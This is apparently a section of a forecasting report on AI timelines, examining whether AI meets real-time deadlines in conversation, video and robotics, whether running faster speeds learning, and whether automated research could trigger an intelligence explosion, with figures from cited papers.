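| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Competence | Superhuman AI researcher in 2027 | Open |

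## Responding in time: conversation, video and robots

A fast, cheap and competent system may still be unable to take part in a conversation or a physical task, because each response has a deadline and a high average speed doesn't ensure that the system meets every one. If a robot arm computes 99 movements in 10 milliseconds each but takes two seconds to compute the next, it freezes for those two seconds.

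### How much time there is

In informal conversation, the gap between one speaker and the next averages about 200 milliseconds. According to CORDIS's *Turn-taking in human communication*, a summary of an EU research project, people need about 600 milliseconds to prepare a one-word reply and 1,500 milliseconds to prepare a simple sentence. To reply within that gap, they have to start preparing a single word at least 400 milliseconds before the other person stops talking, and a sentence at least 1,300 milliseconds before. They do this by predicting how the speaker will finish, and they keep listening in case the prediction is wrong. Stivers and colleagues studied ten languages in *Universals and cultural variation in turn-taking in conversation* (2009) and found that the average gap in each was within 250 milliseconds of the overall mean.

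Video at 30 frames per second brings a new image every 33 milliseconds, so a system that has to react to each frame before the next one arrives must do so within that time. If it only has to keep up with the video, it can process several frames together and respond a little later, as long as the delay doesn't keep growing. Engineers measure processing speed with the real-time factor, the seconds of computing needed for each second of input. A system keeps up if its factor is below 1.

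Robots need commands at a fixed rate. At 50 commands per second, a robot needs a new one every 20 milliseconds. But π0, a robot model from 2024, takes 76 milliseconds to compute its actions on a gaming graphics card, according to *Real-Time Robot Execution with Masked Action Chunking* (2026). Balance has a stricter deadline. The robot company Figure updates its humanoid robot's balance every millisecond.

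These deadlines leave a large language model almost no time to reason. The 70-billion-weight model in the earlier hardware example takes about 11 milliseconds per token, so it could write 18 tokens in a conversational gap, three in a video frame and one between robot commands. GPT-6 Astra takes 3 to 200 seconds to start answering, depending on effort, which is 15 to 1,000 times the usual gap in conversation.

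### Carmack's video meeting

Carmack requires that his AI be able to join a video call, which limits how slowly it can respond but not how much hardware it can use. He said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that it might need "a huge data center full of computers", but that he would only consider methods that could run at about 30 frames per second.

Carmack wanted people to teach the AI, and he imagined a specialist in child development praising and correcting it. Engineers can't slow down a teacher to suit a slow AI, as they can a simulated world. If the AI took an hour to react to each remark, a lesson with 60 exchanges would last two and a half days. Carmack also thought working through problems with an AI on a video call would help convince people it was intelligent.

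He did not think the AI needed a body. He said that having to operate in real time with physical objects was an "enormous handicap" for AGI research, because mechanical parts keep failing and a simulated world can provide much of the same experience. He expected robot bodies to become very valuable once AGI existed.

### Jang's three requirements

Eric Jang, who worked on AI at the humanoid robot company 1X, wanted AI to keep pace with people in the physical world as well. Jang's *Ultra Instinct* (2025) sorts decisions by how often they must be made, from choosing a project, which may take weeks, to swerving to avoid a crash, which takes a fraction of a second. By Jang's estimate, people in conversation respond five to ten times per second and decide where to look and how to move about ten times per second. Chat assistants responded only once or twice per second. Voice assistants took 500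 to 1,000 milliseconds to reply, which Jang compared to phoning a friend on a bad connection.

With a reaction time of 100 milliseconds, an assistant could nod along as someone talks, open a door for a person walking toward it, or stop speaking when a listener looks ready to interrupt. Jang argues that this takes fast reactions, long context and deep thought at the same time. In an emotional conversation, for example, a good listener notices brief facial expressions, remembers what the other person said much earlier and thinks hard about what to say. Jang knew of no model that was good at all three, though there were models good at each.

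Responding quickly conflicts with thinking well because long reasoning and long contexts both delay a response, while a smaller, faster model usually reasons less well. Video makes this conflict worse because it adds so much context. Jang contrasts the 10 bits per second of conscious perception with the estimated 10⁹ bits per second that people's senses take in. One token per second from a vocabulary of 1,024 (2¹⁰) could carry those 10 bits, but nobody knew how to compress video, sound and touch that much in real time.

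*Why Full-Duplex Speech Models Collapse in Long Conversations* (2026) measured the conflict between speed and long context. PersonaPlex, a full-duplex model, which can take in speech while it is speaking, needed only 0.60 seconds of computing per second of audio, but it eventually produced gibberish in all 40 test runs. An existing method of managing its memory prevented this but raised the computing time to 1.03 seconds. At that rate, the model would be about 2 seconds behind after a minute and 19 seconds after ten. The researchers then found a method that adjusts one stored entry per step instead of all of them. It also prevented the gibberish in every run and took only 0.75 seconds, so better engineering can reduce the conflict.

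### Fast speech, slow reasoning

Developers usually deal with the conflict by dividing the work. A fast model handles the conversation from moment to moment, while a slower and more capable one reasons in the background.

Thinking Machines' *Interaction Models* describes a system of this kind from May 2026, TML-Interaction-Small. Its fast model takes in 200 milliseconds of sound and video, produces 200 milliseconds of output, and repeats, so it can change its reply mid-sentence if the user interrupts or does something on camera. When a question needs more thought, the fast model sends the whole conversation to a background model, keeps talking, and works in the result when it arrives.

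In Thinking Machines' tests, the system began its replies after 0.40 seconds, compared with 0.57 to 2.14 seconds for its competitors. On a test of spoken reasoning questions, the fast model scored 75.7% alone and 96.5% with the background model. The fast model has 276 billion weights but uses only 12 billion at a time, and the company says its larger models are still too slow for live conversation. OpenAI's GPT-realtime-2.0 doesn't divide the work between two models, and raising its reasoning effort from the lowest setting to the highest increased its reply delay from 1.18 to 1.63 seconds.

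A system can start a spoken reply sooner if a fast model says the first few words while a slower one composes the rest. *RelayS2S* (Mai and Liang, 2026) tested this approach and found that in 90% of cases, the first words were ready within 81 milliseconds, compared with 1,006 when the slow model worked alone. These times exclude network delays and text-to-speech conversion. But if the system has to look up the information the user wants, a quick opening doesn't bring the answer any sooner.

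*Full-Duplex-Bench-v3* (2026) tested voice agents on requests that required them to use other software. The fastest agent finished in 4.25 seconds and the slowest in 10.12. One agent, Ultravox, nearly always began with a phrase such as "Let me check on that". It started speaking after 3.88 seconds, among the fastest times, but took 8.40 seconds to finish the task, partly because it didn't start the search until it had spoken. It also interrupted the user in 48% of cases.

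OpenAI's GPT-Live, which has powered ChatGPT's voice feature since July 2026, also divides the work. In *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI*, Uberti and Malkani (2026) explain that OpenAI put the audio on a separate path so that a slow search doesn't hold up the conversation. The voice model can cover a short wait by talking, but not a long one, so OpenAI loads the conversation into the reasoning model before the user asks anything difficult. When a conversation grows too long, a second copy of the voice model loads a shortened version of it while the first copy keeps talking, and then takes over.

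Developers can now pair the voice model GPT-Live with GPT-6 Astra, according to OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026). At medium effort, the setting OpenAI used for its customer-service tests, GPT-6 Astra takes about 6 seconds to begin an answer. GPT-Live has to fill that delay, which is about 30 times the usual gap between turns in conversation.

### Robots that plan their movements in advance

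Many robots now use vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into motor commands. Because these models are slow, they produce commands in batches called action chunks. In the simplest design, the robot carries out one chunk, then stops until the next is ready.

*vla.cpp* (2026) measured the cost of waiting on a robot arm that moved cups into a box. Each chunk had 25 commands and took 1.25 seconds to carry out, so the average rate was roughly:

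commands per second = 25 ÷ (delay in seconds + 1.25)

This gives 18.4 commands per second with a delay of 0.11 seconds and 5.1 with a delay of 3.65 seconds. The measured rates were 17.7 and 5.0.

The robot can avoid these pauses if the model computes the next chunk while the robot is still carrying out the current one, much as people prepare a reply before the other speaker has finished. *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* (2025) calls this overlap the first requirement of a real-time system. With a delay of 76 milliseconds and a command every 20 milliseconds, the model has to start at least four commands before the current chunk runs out.

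*Gemini Robotics* (2025) combines this method with a division between a large, slow model in a data center and a small, fast model that runs on the robot and produces the commands. Google reduced the large model's response time from seconds to under 160 milliseconds. The whole system takes about 250 milliseconds to turn a camera image into a new chunk of commands. The robot receives 50 commands per second, so it needs at least 13 in reserve to keep moving during each delay.

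The drawback is that the robot acts on old information, because its arm keeps moving between the model receiving an image and the robot starting a new chunk. *VLASH* (2025) corrects for this by adding the movements already under way to the arm's last known position. The model can then plan from where the arm will be, but it still can't account for other changes since the image, such as a person moving the cup.

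*FASTER* (2026) argues that researchers have concentrated on smooth movement and often overlooked reaction time. Suppose a model takes 250 milliseconds to produce each chunk and starts the next as soon as it finishes the last. If the cup moves just after the camera takes an image, the model won't receive a new image for 250 milliseconds and will then need another 250 to respond. The robot therefore takes 250 to 500 milliseconds to react, even though its motors receive a command every 20 milliseconds. *Real-Time Execution with Autoregressive Policies* (2026) defines real-time execution as an unbroken supply of commands and notes that this doesn't guarantee success at the task.

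A faster model would remove only part of the delay. *Toward Real-Time VLAs* (2026) measured about 51 milliseconds of camera delay on one robot, and another 15 between a command and the resulting movement. That robot would take about 66 milliseconds to react even if its model responded instantly.

Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* (2026) describes a robot controlled by three networks. A slow network interprets the scene and plans, a second sets targets for the joints 200 times per second, and a third controls balance and contact 1,000 times per second. The third can run that fast because it doesn't have to understand language or choose goals.

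### Which deadlines AI already meets

AI systems produce steady output fast enough to meet real-time deadlines, but general models still react to unexpected events more slowly than people do. Models have almost caught up in speech. *DuplexSLA* (2026) describes a research model that takes its turn after about 0.30 seconds, though *From Turn-Taking to Synchronous Dialogue* (2025), a survey of such models, puts the requirement for natural conversation at under 0.2 seconds.

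| Task | Time allowed | Measured result | Deadline met? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep up with live speech | 1 second per second of audio | 0.75 seconds | Yes | *Why Full-Duplex Speech Models Collapse in Long Conversations* |
| Reply in conversation | About 200 ms | About 300 ms | Nearly | *DuplexSLA* |
| React to each video frame | 33 ms | Works in steps of 200 ms | No | Thinking Machines |
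| Send 50 robot commands per second | 20 ms | 20 ms | Yes, by planning in advance | *Gemini Robotics* |
| React to an unexpected event | 100 ms (Jang's target) | At least 250 ms | No | *Gemini Robotics* |
| Adjust a robot's balance | 1 ms | 1 ms | Yes, with a specialized network | Figure |

Carmack's video meeting doesn't require AI to react to every frame, since people don't react that quickly either. By late 2026 AI could take part in such a meeting, with some gaps. TML-Interaction-Small can watch someone exercise and count the repetitions aloud. The other commercial systems that Thinking Machines tested on this task stayed silent or gave wrong answers. GPT-Live had no video or screen sharing at launch, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026). Neither system has been shown to learn lasting lessons from the people it talks to, which was Carmack's purpose.

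Few forecasters have said when general AI systems will work in real time in the physical world. Jang predicted that by late 2027 "your grandma's favorite AGI" would probably be a robot instead of ChatGPT or Claude. He also expected people to consider an AI incomplete by then if it couldn't act intelligently at every pace from one decision per ten seconds to ten per second. Jang was recruiting for a company that makes such robots, and a robot's popularity depends on its price and reliability as well as its speed. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders were much more cautious, giving a 60% chance of cheap, good robots by 2043. With a year left, Jang's forecast looks more plausible for conversation than for robots, which would have to react at least 2.5 times as fast as Gemini Robotics did in 2025.

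## Whether running faster means learning faster

A system that responds in time may still learn slowly. What it learns in a day depends on how much experience it gets and how much it improves from each unit of experience, which researchers call sample efficiency:

learning per day = experience per day × sample efficiency

Running faster only increases the rate at which a learner gains experience, and only where the experience itself can come faster. If a person needs 30 years of experience to become an expert, an AI with the same sample efficiency running at ten times human speed would need 3 years. With a tenth of a person's sample efficiency, it would need 300 years of experience, which would take 30 years at that speed. If it learns from patients who take a week to respond to a treatment, a faster computer hardly helps.

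### The lifetime argument

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes works through the 30-year case in *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”* (2021). The lifetime anchor, one of the estimates in Cotra's 2020 report, assumes that training a human-level system takes about as much computation as a brain performs from birth to age 30. Thirty years is about 10⁹ seconds, so at 10¹⁵ operations per second the total is 10²⁴ operations. Cotra gave this estimate only 5% weight, partly because that much computation cost about $10 million in 2019. Many companies could have afforded it, but none had built such a system.

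Byrnes replies that someone has to discover an algorithm before anyone can run it. He assumes, for the sake of argument, that researchers eventually work out how the brain learns and write a program that learns the same way. The program would then be about as sample-efficient as a person, and the only remaining question would be how quickly it could get through 30 years of experience.

For a rough answer, Byrnes uses AlphaStar, a program from DeepMind that plays the strategy game *StarCraft II*. Its training took 14 days and about 10²³ operations. At that rate, 10²⁴ operations would take 140 days, so the learner would run at about 80 times human speed:

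(30 × 365 days) ÷ 140 days ≈ 78

This works only if a brain-like program divides among many chips as easily as AlphaStar did. Byrnes considers a more pessimistic comparison, based on how fast computers can pass signals, in which the supercomputers of 2015 fell slightly short of running a brain in real time. Training might then take decades. He thinks this is too pessimistic because most connections in the brain are short, so most signals would stay within one chip, which he estimates would cut the traffic between chips about a thousandfold. He also doubts that a learner needs the full 30 years, since the smartest 15-year-olds already program better than most adults.

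### Many copies at ordinary speed

A commenter on Byrnes's essay objected that the speed of one copy matters little, because developers can run many at once. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and Go, learned in a few hours because hundreds or thousands of copies played at the same time, each at an ordinary speed.

Byrnes answered with a thought experiment in which engineers make ten copies of a model with the mind of an eight-year-old. For an hour, one copy reads about trucks, another watches a baking show and a third builds a sandcastle in virtual reality. Byrnes thinks the engineers could, to some extent, combine the copies into one model that knows as much as if it had done all ten things in turn, provided the subjects are different enough and the copies are merged often. But some learning has to happen in order, as when people learn multiplication before exponentiation, and exponentiation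 before more abstract algebra. He didn't know how far below 30 years this method could bring the total.

Steinhardt's forecast for 2030 includes a much larger version of the idea, which he credits to the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton. Each copy of a model learns from its own conversations and sends the changes in its weights to a central server, which averages them and applies them to every copy. If a million copies do this at human speed, they gain a million days of experience per day, or about 2,700 years, which Steinhardt rounds to 2,500.

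He arrived at a million copies in two ways. He divided his forecast of 1.8 million years of work by a training time of at most 1.2 years, which gives at least 1.5 million copies. He also estimated that ChatGPT's 13 million daily users in January 2023 received about 50,000 days' worth of text per day. A service 20 times as large would provide a million days' worth.

### How far copies can replace speed

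During training, a computer calculates which small change in the weights would most reduce the model's error on an example. The answer for a single example is noisy, which makes it a poor guide to how the model should change, but averaging over a batch cancels much of the noise. Once the batch is large enough, the average is almost exact and further examples add little. The size at which this starts to happen is called the critical batch size.

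Steinhardt relies on a 2018 analysis by McCandlish and colleagues, which relates batch size to the number of successive updates and the total number of examples a model needs:

updates = minimum updates × (1 + critical batch size ÷ batch size)

examples = minimum examples × (1 + batch size ÷ critical batch size)

For a critical batch size of one million, the formulas give:

| Batch size | Updates (multiple of the minimum) | Examples (multiple of the minimum) |
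|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 101 | 1.01 |
| 100,000 | 11 | 1.1 |
| 1 million | 2 | 2 |
| 10 million | 1.1 | 11 |
| 100 million | 1.01 | 101 |

Increasing the batch from 10,000 to 100,000 examples cuts the number of updates about ninefold and needs few extra examples, so in this range extra copies are nearly as good as extra speed. Increasing it from 1 million to 100 million only halves the updates and uses 50 times as many examples. Steinhardt notes that developers routinely use batches in the millions. The commenter on Byrnes's essay expects the useful batch size to be even larger for an AGI, because the critical batch size grows with the difficulty and variety of the tasks. In one experiment the commenter cites, an image-recognition network needed 117,000 updates with small batches but only 3,000 when each update used the whole dataset.

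Running more copies can't reduce the number of updates a model needs below a minimum, and each update has to wait for results. Suppose a skill takes 10,000 successive updates. If each attempt shows its result within a second, the updates can take less than three hours. If each result takes an hour, they take 417 days, even with a million copies.

The figure of 2,500 years per day therefore measures the amount of experience but not how far each lesson builds on earlier ones. Even if a million copies start each morning from what the whole group learned the day before, after a year the model has had only 365 days in sequence. That may be plenty for learning a million separate facts about customers, but it is much less useful for a subject in which each step depends on the one before, because throughput can't replace serial speed. The copies also answer whatever users ask, while a good student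 looks for gaps in their own knowledge and works on those.

### How much experience AI needs

AlphaStar is the standard example of low sample efficiency. It first imitated recorded human games, then played against versions of itself for the equivalent of about 60,000 years. A professional who has played eight hours a day for ten years has a little over three years of experience, so AlphaStar needed about 18,000 times as much. It still reached the game's top league after weeks of training, because DeepMind could run many copies of the game at high speed, which made up for how little AlphaStar learned from each game.

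Carmack compares people and programs on much simpler games in *UpperBound 25 talk notes* (2025). Researchers usually let a program play an Atari game for 200 million frames, which is 926 hours at 60 frames per second, or more than a month of nonstop play. A graduate student can learn the same game in about an hour. On those figures, the program would have to play at more than 900 times normal speed to learn as quickly as the student.

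But the student has an unfair advantage, having seen and handled objects for decades. Carmack likens the program to a baby that opens its eyes for the first time and masters a game within a month. A commenter on Byrnes's essay adds that ten years of childhood last roughly 10⁸ seconds, which is about the number of frames the program needs. Much of the gap may therefore come from what people learn before they first play the game.

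Newer programs, such as EfficientZero and BBF, can learn Atari games from about two hours of play. But Carmack writes in his notes that some of them run orders of magnitude too slowly to play live. They learn more from each frame by doing more computation on it. A faster computer could finish that computation before the next frame arrives, so speed can also indirectly increase how much a program learns from each frame.

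Language models need a great deal of experience too. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens, or about 225 billion words, which would take a person about 1,400 years to read at 300 words per minute. By one rough estimate, a person reads, hears and thinks a total of a billion words in a lifetime. People sometimes need very little experience to learn something. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders quote the founder of a medical AI company, who found that a radiologist can recognize a rare condition after seeing one case.

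Once trained, a language model can learn from text in its prompt much faster than it learned in training, without any change to its weights. GPT-6 Astra had a large lead over human volunteers on the unfamiliar web tasks in *Realtime-Bench*, which is strong evidence that AI doesn't always learn from new experience more slowly than people do. However, it is hard to make what a model learns this way last beyond the prompt.

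### Learning without forgetting

According to Carmack's notes, when a program masters one Atari game, spends millions of steps on others and then returns to the first, it starts out playing almost at random, though it relearns the game faster than it did the first time. Researchers call this loss of skill catastrophic forgetting. Each update slightly changes nearly all the weights, and after billions of updates even small random changes can destroy what the program knew. People, by contrast, keep much of a skill for years without practice.

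Carmack suspects that this is why language models need such large batches. Each batch mixes passages from millions of places, so the model keeps seeing every subject. If it read one book after another, it would forget each book while reading the next, even with unlimited time. If it read random passages one at a time, a million updates might pass between two mentions of an obscure topic.

If Carmack is right, a single fast copy that learns from one stream of events can't replace a million slow ones, because running it ten times as fast would also make it forget each book sooner after learning it.

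One remedy is to store old experience and mix it with the new. Carmack thinks a program could keep a perfect record of everything it has seen, since terabytes of storage are affordable. But a program that trains only on stored experience can drift into what he calls "a coherent fantasy untested by reality," because it never tests its new ideas.

Carmack also reports little sign that learning many games makes the next one easier for a program, though it should. OpenAI once ran a contest to encourage fast learning in *Sonic the Hedgehog*, and he notes that the winners learned from scratch. DeepMind's Gato, a single model that could play many games, had more trouble with a new game after training on others. Carmack proposes a test in which a program cycles through a set of games and is scored only on the last cycle, so that it has to learn quickly and remember.

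Evidence from language models is also discouraging, although they know far more to begin with. The agents in Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers* experiment gained almost nothing from each game, so playing ten times as fast wouldn't help them much.

### Whether AI must learn faster than people

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders treat fast learning as a separate step in their forecast and give it a 40% chance by 2043, assuming that suitable algorithms exist. They point out that people learn skilled work by trying things in sequence over 20 to 30 years. If AI learned the same way and at the same pace, a system invented in 2043 would not finish its education until 2073. Copying would help once part of that education was complete. A developer could train one AI to the level of a chemistry graduate and then have copies of it study every branch of chemistry, but training the first one would still take the full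 time.

Their example of sequential learning is a chef who bakes 100 soufflés, improving the technique after each one. An AI chef can't do this any faster than a person, because the soufflés take just as long to bake. With 100 ovens it could bake them all at once, but then it might make the same mistake 100 times before learning anything. It would do better to try 100 different mixtures of ingredients, since those trials don't depend on each other.

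Allyn-Feuer and Sanders list three ways around the problem:

- **Simulation.** Developers build realistic simulations of the tasks and let AI practice in them.
- **Recordings.** Developers record people at work on a huge scale, perhaps with cameras and body sensors, and train AI on the data.
- **Shared practice.** Many robots practice in the real world and update one model, as in Steinhardt's proposal.

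They doubted that any of these would work quickly enough for all the tasks in a modern economy.

One reader replied that AI already learns much faster than people, because training a language model takes far less than a human lifetime and covers far more data. Sanders answered that some models learn some things faster, but this doesn't mean AGI will learn everything faster. Self-driving cars, for instance, were taking much longer to learn to drive than teenagers do.

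Both are right about their own examples, which differ in where the experience comes from. AlphaZero played 44 million games in nine hours, about 1,400 per second, and a simple program could determine who had won. A self-driving car has to drive on real roads, and people have to supervise it and label its mistakes. By 2023 Waymo had been developing them for 14 years, and Allyn-Feuer and Sanders judged that its cars still drove worse than people. Driverless taxis have since become a commercial service in several cities, so slow feedback delayed the skill but didn't prevent it.

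The 40% estimate also depends on when AI can first learn as well as a person. A system invented in 2042 would have one year to learn everything, while one invented in 2028 would have 15. Much office work is also reading and writing, which AI can learn from existing text far faster than a person reads.

### Simulated and physical experience

A simple calculation shows how much waiting matters. Suppose a learner thinks for a while, tries something and waits for the result:

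lessons per day = 86,400 ÷ (thinking seconds ÷ speedup + waiting seconds)

A learner that thinks for 60 seconds and waits 540 seconds for the result of each lesson gets 144 lessons a day. If it thinks ten times as fast, it gets 158. If a simulation also produces the results ten times as fast, it gets 1,440.

| Source of experience | What sets the pace | Does a faster computer provide more of it? |
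|---|---|---|
| Chess against itself | Computation | Yes |
| Programs and proofs that software can check | Mostly computation | Yes, unless the checks are slow |
| Driving in a simulator | Computation | Yes, but the simulator's errors limit what it can teach |
| Laboratory experiments | Chemical and biological processes | No |
| Patients | The course of the illness | No |
| Customers and teachers | How fast people respond | No |

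More copies can help with the last three rows if there are enough laboratories, patients or customers, but each result takes as long as before.

Simulators can also be limited because developers have to know how the world works before they can imitate it, and that is often what they want the AI to learn. Google DeepMind's Genie 3 requires less of this knowledge because it is a trained model that generates worlds a user or an AI agent can explore. According to NeurIPS's *Keynote #9 Genie 3*, it runs in real time at 24 frames per second and stays consistent for minutes. An agent in one of these worlds therefore gains experience no faster than it would in reality, and it couldn't practice a task that takes all day. Developers could still run many worlds at once, including dangerous ones.

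Carmack strongly favored simulation in 2022. He said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that he would almost write off anyone who made a physical body central to their approach. Years of building rockets had taught him that a part can work four times and fail on the fifth. A simulation can also run faster than real time, given spare computing power.

By 2025 Carmack's company, Keen Technologies, was teaching a robot to play Atari games with a real joystick. According to Amii's *Keen Technologies Research Directions* (2025), a summary from the institute that hosted his talk, he thought AI research had become too comfortable with turn-based simulations. In an ordinary simulator, each action takes effect at once, but in reality it takes effect late. Carmack wrote in his notes that older learning programs mostly cope with this delay, while many of the newest and most efficient ones "fall apart."

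*Physical Atari* (Javed, Modayil and colleagues, including Carmack, 2026) reports the results of this work. A camera films the screen, and three motors move the joystick and press its button. Excluding the time the program takes to choose an action, the delay from a change on the screen to a completed movement is about 165 milliseconds, similar to a person's reaction time. The program sends each action as soon as it is chosen, then learns until the next frame arrives. Each update combines 4 recent moments with 12 drawn at random from its stored experience.

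The robot learned six games, including *Pong* and *Ms. Pac-Man*, at 30 frames per second. Each run lasted about five and a half hours, and the program improved at every game. The experiments took nearly 145 hours in all and needed no human help. The program learned continually in real time, but it was small and learned one game at a time. The experiments don't show that a language model could do the same, or that the robot would remember *Pong* after a week of other games.

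The project also confirmed part of Carmack's earlier complaint. Plastic gears wore out, screws came loose, and the robot's jerky movements ruined joysticks that people can use for years. Javed and colleagues solved these problems with metal gears, smoother movements and a reflex that briefly switches off an overloaded motor. The robot then ran for weeks without a mechanical failure. But even with a faster computer, one robot would still have needed five and a half hours to get five and a half hours of play.

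The best case for physical experience comes from a second experiment. Javed and colleagues trained programs on one robot and tested them on another built to the same design. Scores fell on all six games. In *Pong* the program moved the paddle the right way but kept narrowly missing the ball. If tiny differences between two robots can lower scores, the larger differences between a simulation and reality could lower them further. In tests on two of the games, performance improved when the program kept learning on the second robot.

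Byrnes expects developers to combine the two kinds of experience, training AI mostly on videos, books and virtual worlds, then adding a little real-world practice. Only that last stage would have to run at the speed of the real world. It might take hours when an AI is learning to use a joystick, but it has taken years for driving.

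## Whether faster machines would outpace human research

A machine that learns quickly will outpace human research only if it also turns what it learns into discoveries faster than people do. The oldest argument that this will happen is about one kind of discovery, the design of better machines. In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better ones. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'".

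Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that Good's argument assumes the process can repeat, with each machine designing the next. The argument is also about ability, not speed, so a machine could meet Good's definition and still need a century to design its successor, in which case the explosion would be very slow.

### Solomonoff's timetable

Twenty years later, Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, added estimates of time. Ray Solomonoff, a computer scientist, counted the 1956 meeting that launched AI research as milestone A and listed six more:

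| Milestone | Description | Expected time |
|---|---|---|
| B | A general theory of problem solving | 1 to 50 years away, most likely 2 to 25 |
| C | A machine that can usefully work on improving itself | 5 to 10 years after B |
| D | A machine that can read and use almost any English text | 5 to 10 years after B |
| E | Near-human problem solving in fields such as mathematics and science | A few years after C and D |
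| F | The capacity of the whole computer science community | About ten years after E |
| G | Many times that capacity | About 2036 in his worked example |

Two equations explain how the last step could happen so quickly. Solomonoff treated AI systems as additions to the community of computer scientists, which starts at size 1 with people alone:

growth of the community per year = yearly spending × computing power per dollar

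growth rate of computing power per dollar = 0.173 × size of the community

With the coefficient set at 0.173, computing power per dollar doubles every four years when the community has size 1. Once AI has doubled the community, the doubling time falls to two years, so AI researchers get cheaper faster. If developers spend enough in the first year to add a tenth of the human community, the solution to the equations reaches infinity after 11.1 years. Spending a tenth as much delays this only to 21.5 years.

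Solomonoff guessed that a machine with the computing power of a brain cost $10 million in 1985, so 10,000 of them would have cost $100 billion. He expected the price of all 10,000 to fall to $100 million by 2025. Under his equations, spending $10 million a year from then on would lead to the "infinity point" about 11 years later. He took the infinity as a sign that the equations would stop being valid, but thought the research community could still grow at least a hundredfold by then.

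The model leaves out two important obstacles. It assumes that doubling the number of researchers always doubles the rate of progress, however hard the remaining problems are, and that factories can produce better chips as soon as researchers design them.

### The modern argument

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) applies the argument to all technology. Its central claim is that AI's total cognitive labor is growing more than 500 times faster than that of people. The calculation combines three estimates:

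- The cost of running a model of a given ability falls about tenfold a year. GPT-3.5 cost $20 per million tokens in late 2022, and a better model cost about $0.04 less than three years later.
- The computing power available for inference grows about 2.5-fold a year. Together with the falling cost, this lets developers run 25 times as many copies each year.
- Human research effort grows by at most 4% a year.

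A 25-fold yearly increase in AI effort is growth of 2,400%, which is 600 times the 4% growth in human effort. The ratio is about 82 if one compares doubling times instead, since AI effort doubles every 79 days at these rates and human effort every 18 years. A growth rate 500 times as high doesn't mean that AI thinks 500 times faster than people or does 500 times as much research.

The conclusion that AI will bring a century of technological progress within a decade depends on four premises:

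1. AI research effort becomes roughly equal to human research effort.
2. It keeps growing quickly after that.
3. More thinking produces more progress, even though discoveries get harder.
4. Experiments, equipment and other physical limits don't hold progress back too much.

These premises concern throughput, so none of them requires one copy of a system to work in real time. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates that throughput. Its coauthors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and staff from OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI can generate about 10¹³ tokens a day, and models in one test of AI research used about 500,000 tokens on tasks of up to eight hours. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, with a range of 2 to 200 million. This assumes that expert-level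 systems need no more computing power to run than today's.

For the third premise, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* uses an economic model with two kinds of diminishing returns. Researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work, and each advance makes the next one harder. In this model, a tenfold increase in the pace of progress takes 21.5 times as much research effort at the start. Keeping up that pace takes 40% more effort every year, so after ten years the total is:

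21.5 × 1.4¹⁰ ≈ 620 times the original effort

In the paper's conservative scenario, AI research effort grows ten-million-fold in the decade after it matches human research effort, which would produce more than 300 years' worth of progress.

But the speedup depends heavily on whether researchers can divide the work, as a footnote shows. If they do the easily divided tasks first, extra researchers eventually have almost nothing useful to do. Ten million times as much effort then makes progress only about 13 times as fast, even if discoveries don't get harder. If discoveries do get harder, the case for a century of progress in a decade is no longer clear, by the paper's own account.

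### Amdahl's law and the slow parts of research

In 1967 the computer architect Gene Amdahl described the limit on speeding up only part of a job. If a share p of the work becomes s times as fast and the rest stays the same:

overall speedup = 1 ÷ [(1 − p) + p ÷ s]

Suppose a research project takes 100 days, 90 spent thinking and 10 spent waiting for a laboratory. A machine that thinks 50 times as fast cuts the 90 days to 1.8, so the project takes 11.8 days, a speedup of about 8.5. Even an infinitely fast thinker would need 10 days, so the speedup can never exceed 10. Thinking 10 times as fast already makes the project 5.3 times as fast, and thinking 100 times as fast raises that only to 9.2.

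Much of the waiting in AI research is for computers. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that experiments used about 90% of OpenAI's computing power for research and development in 2024, while final training runs used 10%. A million AI researchers with no more chips than before would have many more ideas than they could test.

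Better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs, but they don't necessarily remove this limit. Developers use the freed compute to train larger models, and if experiments have to grow in proportion to those models, the number a company can run stays the same. Chan and colleagues don't know whether experiments scale this way, but they report that if they do, the limited data rule out an explosion through software alone. Small experiments can mislead researchers about large models, though researchers already predict some large-scale results from very small tests. Training the final model also currently takes three months or more in some cases.

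Outside AI research, Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace* lists five things that constrain even a very fast intelligence:

- **The speed of the outside world.** Cells and animals grow at their own pace, and many experiments have to follow one another.
- **A lack of data.** Clever physicists can't settle a question if no particle accelerator has produced the evidence.
- **Complexity.** Nobody can predict some chaotic systems very far ahead.
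- **People.** Laws, clinical trials and habits all slow the use of new inventions.
- **Physical laws.** Nothing travels faster than light, for example.

Amodei still expects AI to compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10, about a tenfold speedup. By Amdahl's law, a system that thinks 100 times as fast can achieve that speedup only if no more than 9% of the work stays at its old pace. Amodei thinks AI will gradually find ways around many of the constraints, for example by designing experiments that need fewer steps.

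*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives similar replies. With abundant AI labor, researchers could spend the equivalent of millions of years planning one experiment and analyzing its results. They could reuse old data, replace some experiments with simulations and run others in parallel. Overall progress could also speed up even if only some fields did, since mathematics doesn't have to wait for particle physics. These replies to critics of the fourth premise are strongest in fields with good simulations and weakest where an experiment has to take years.

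### Two margins of progress

In Amdahl's law, the slow share of the work is fixed, but AI may take over more of it each year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models this for a software intelligence explosion, a self-sustaining acceleration of AI progress without growth in computing hardware or human staff.

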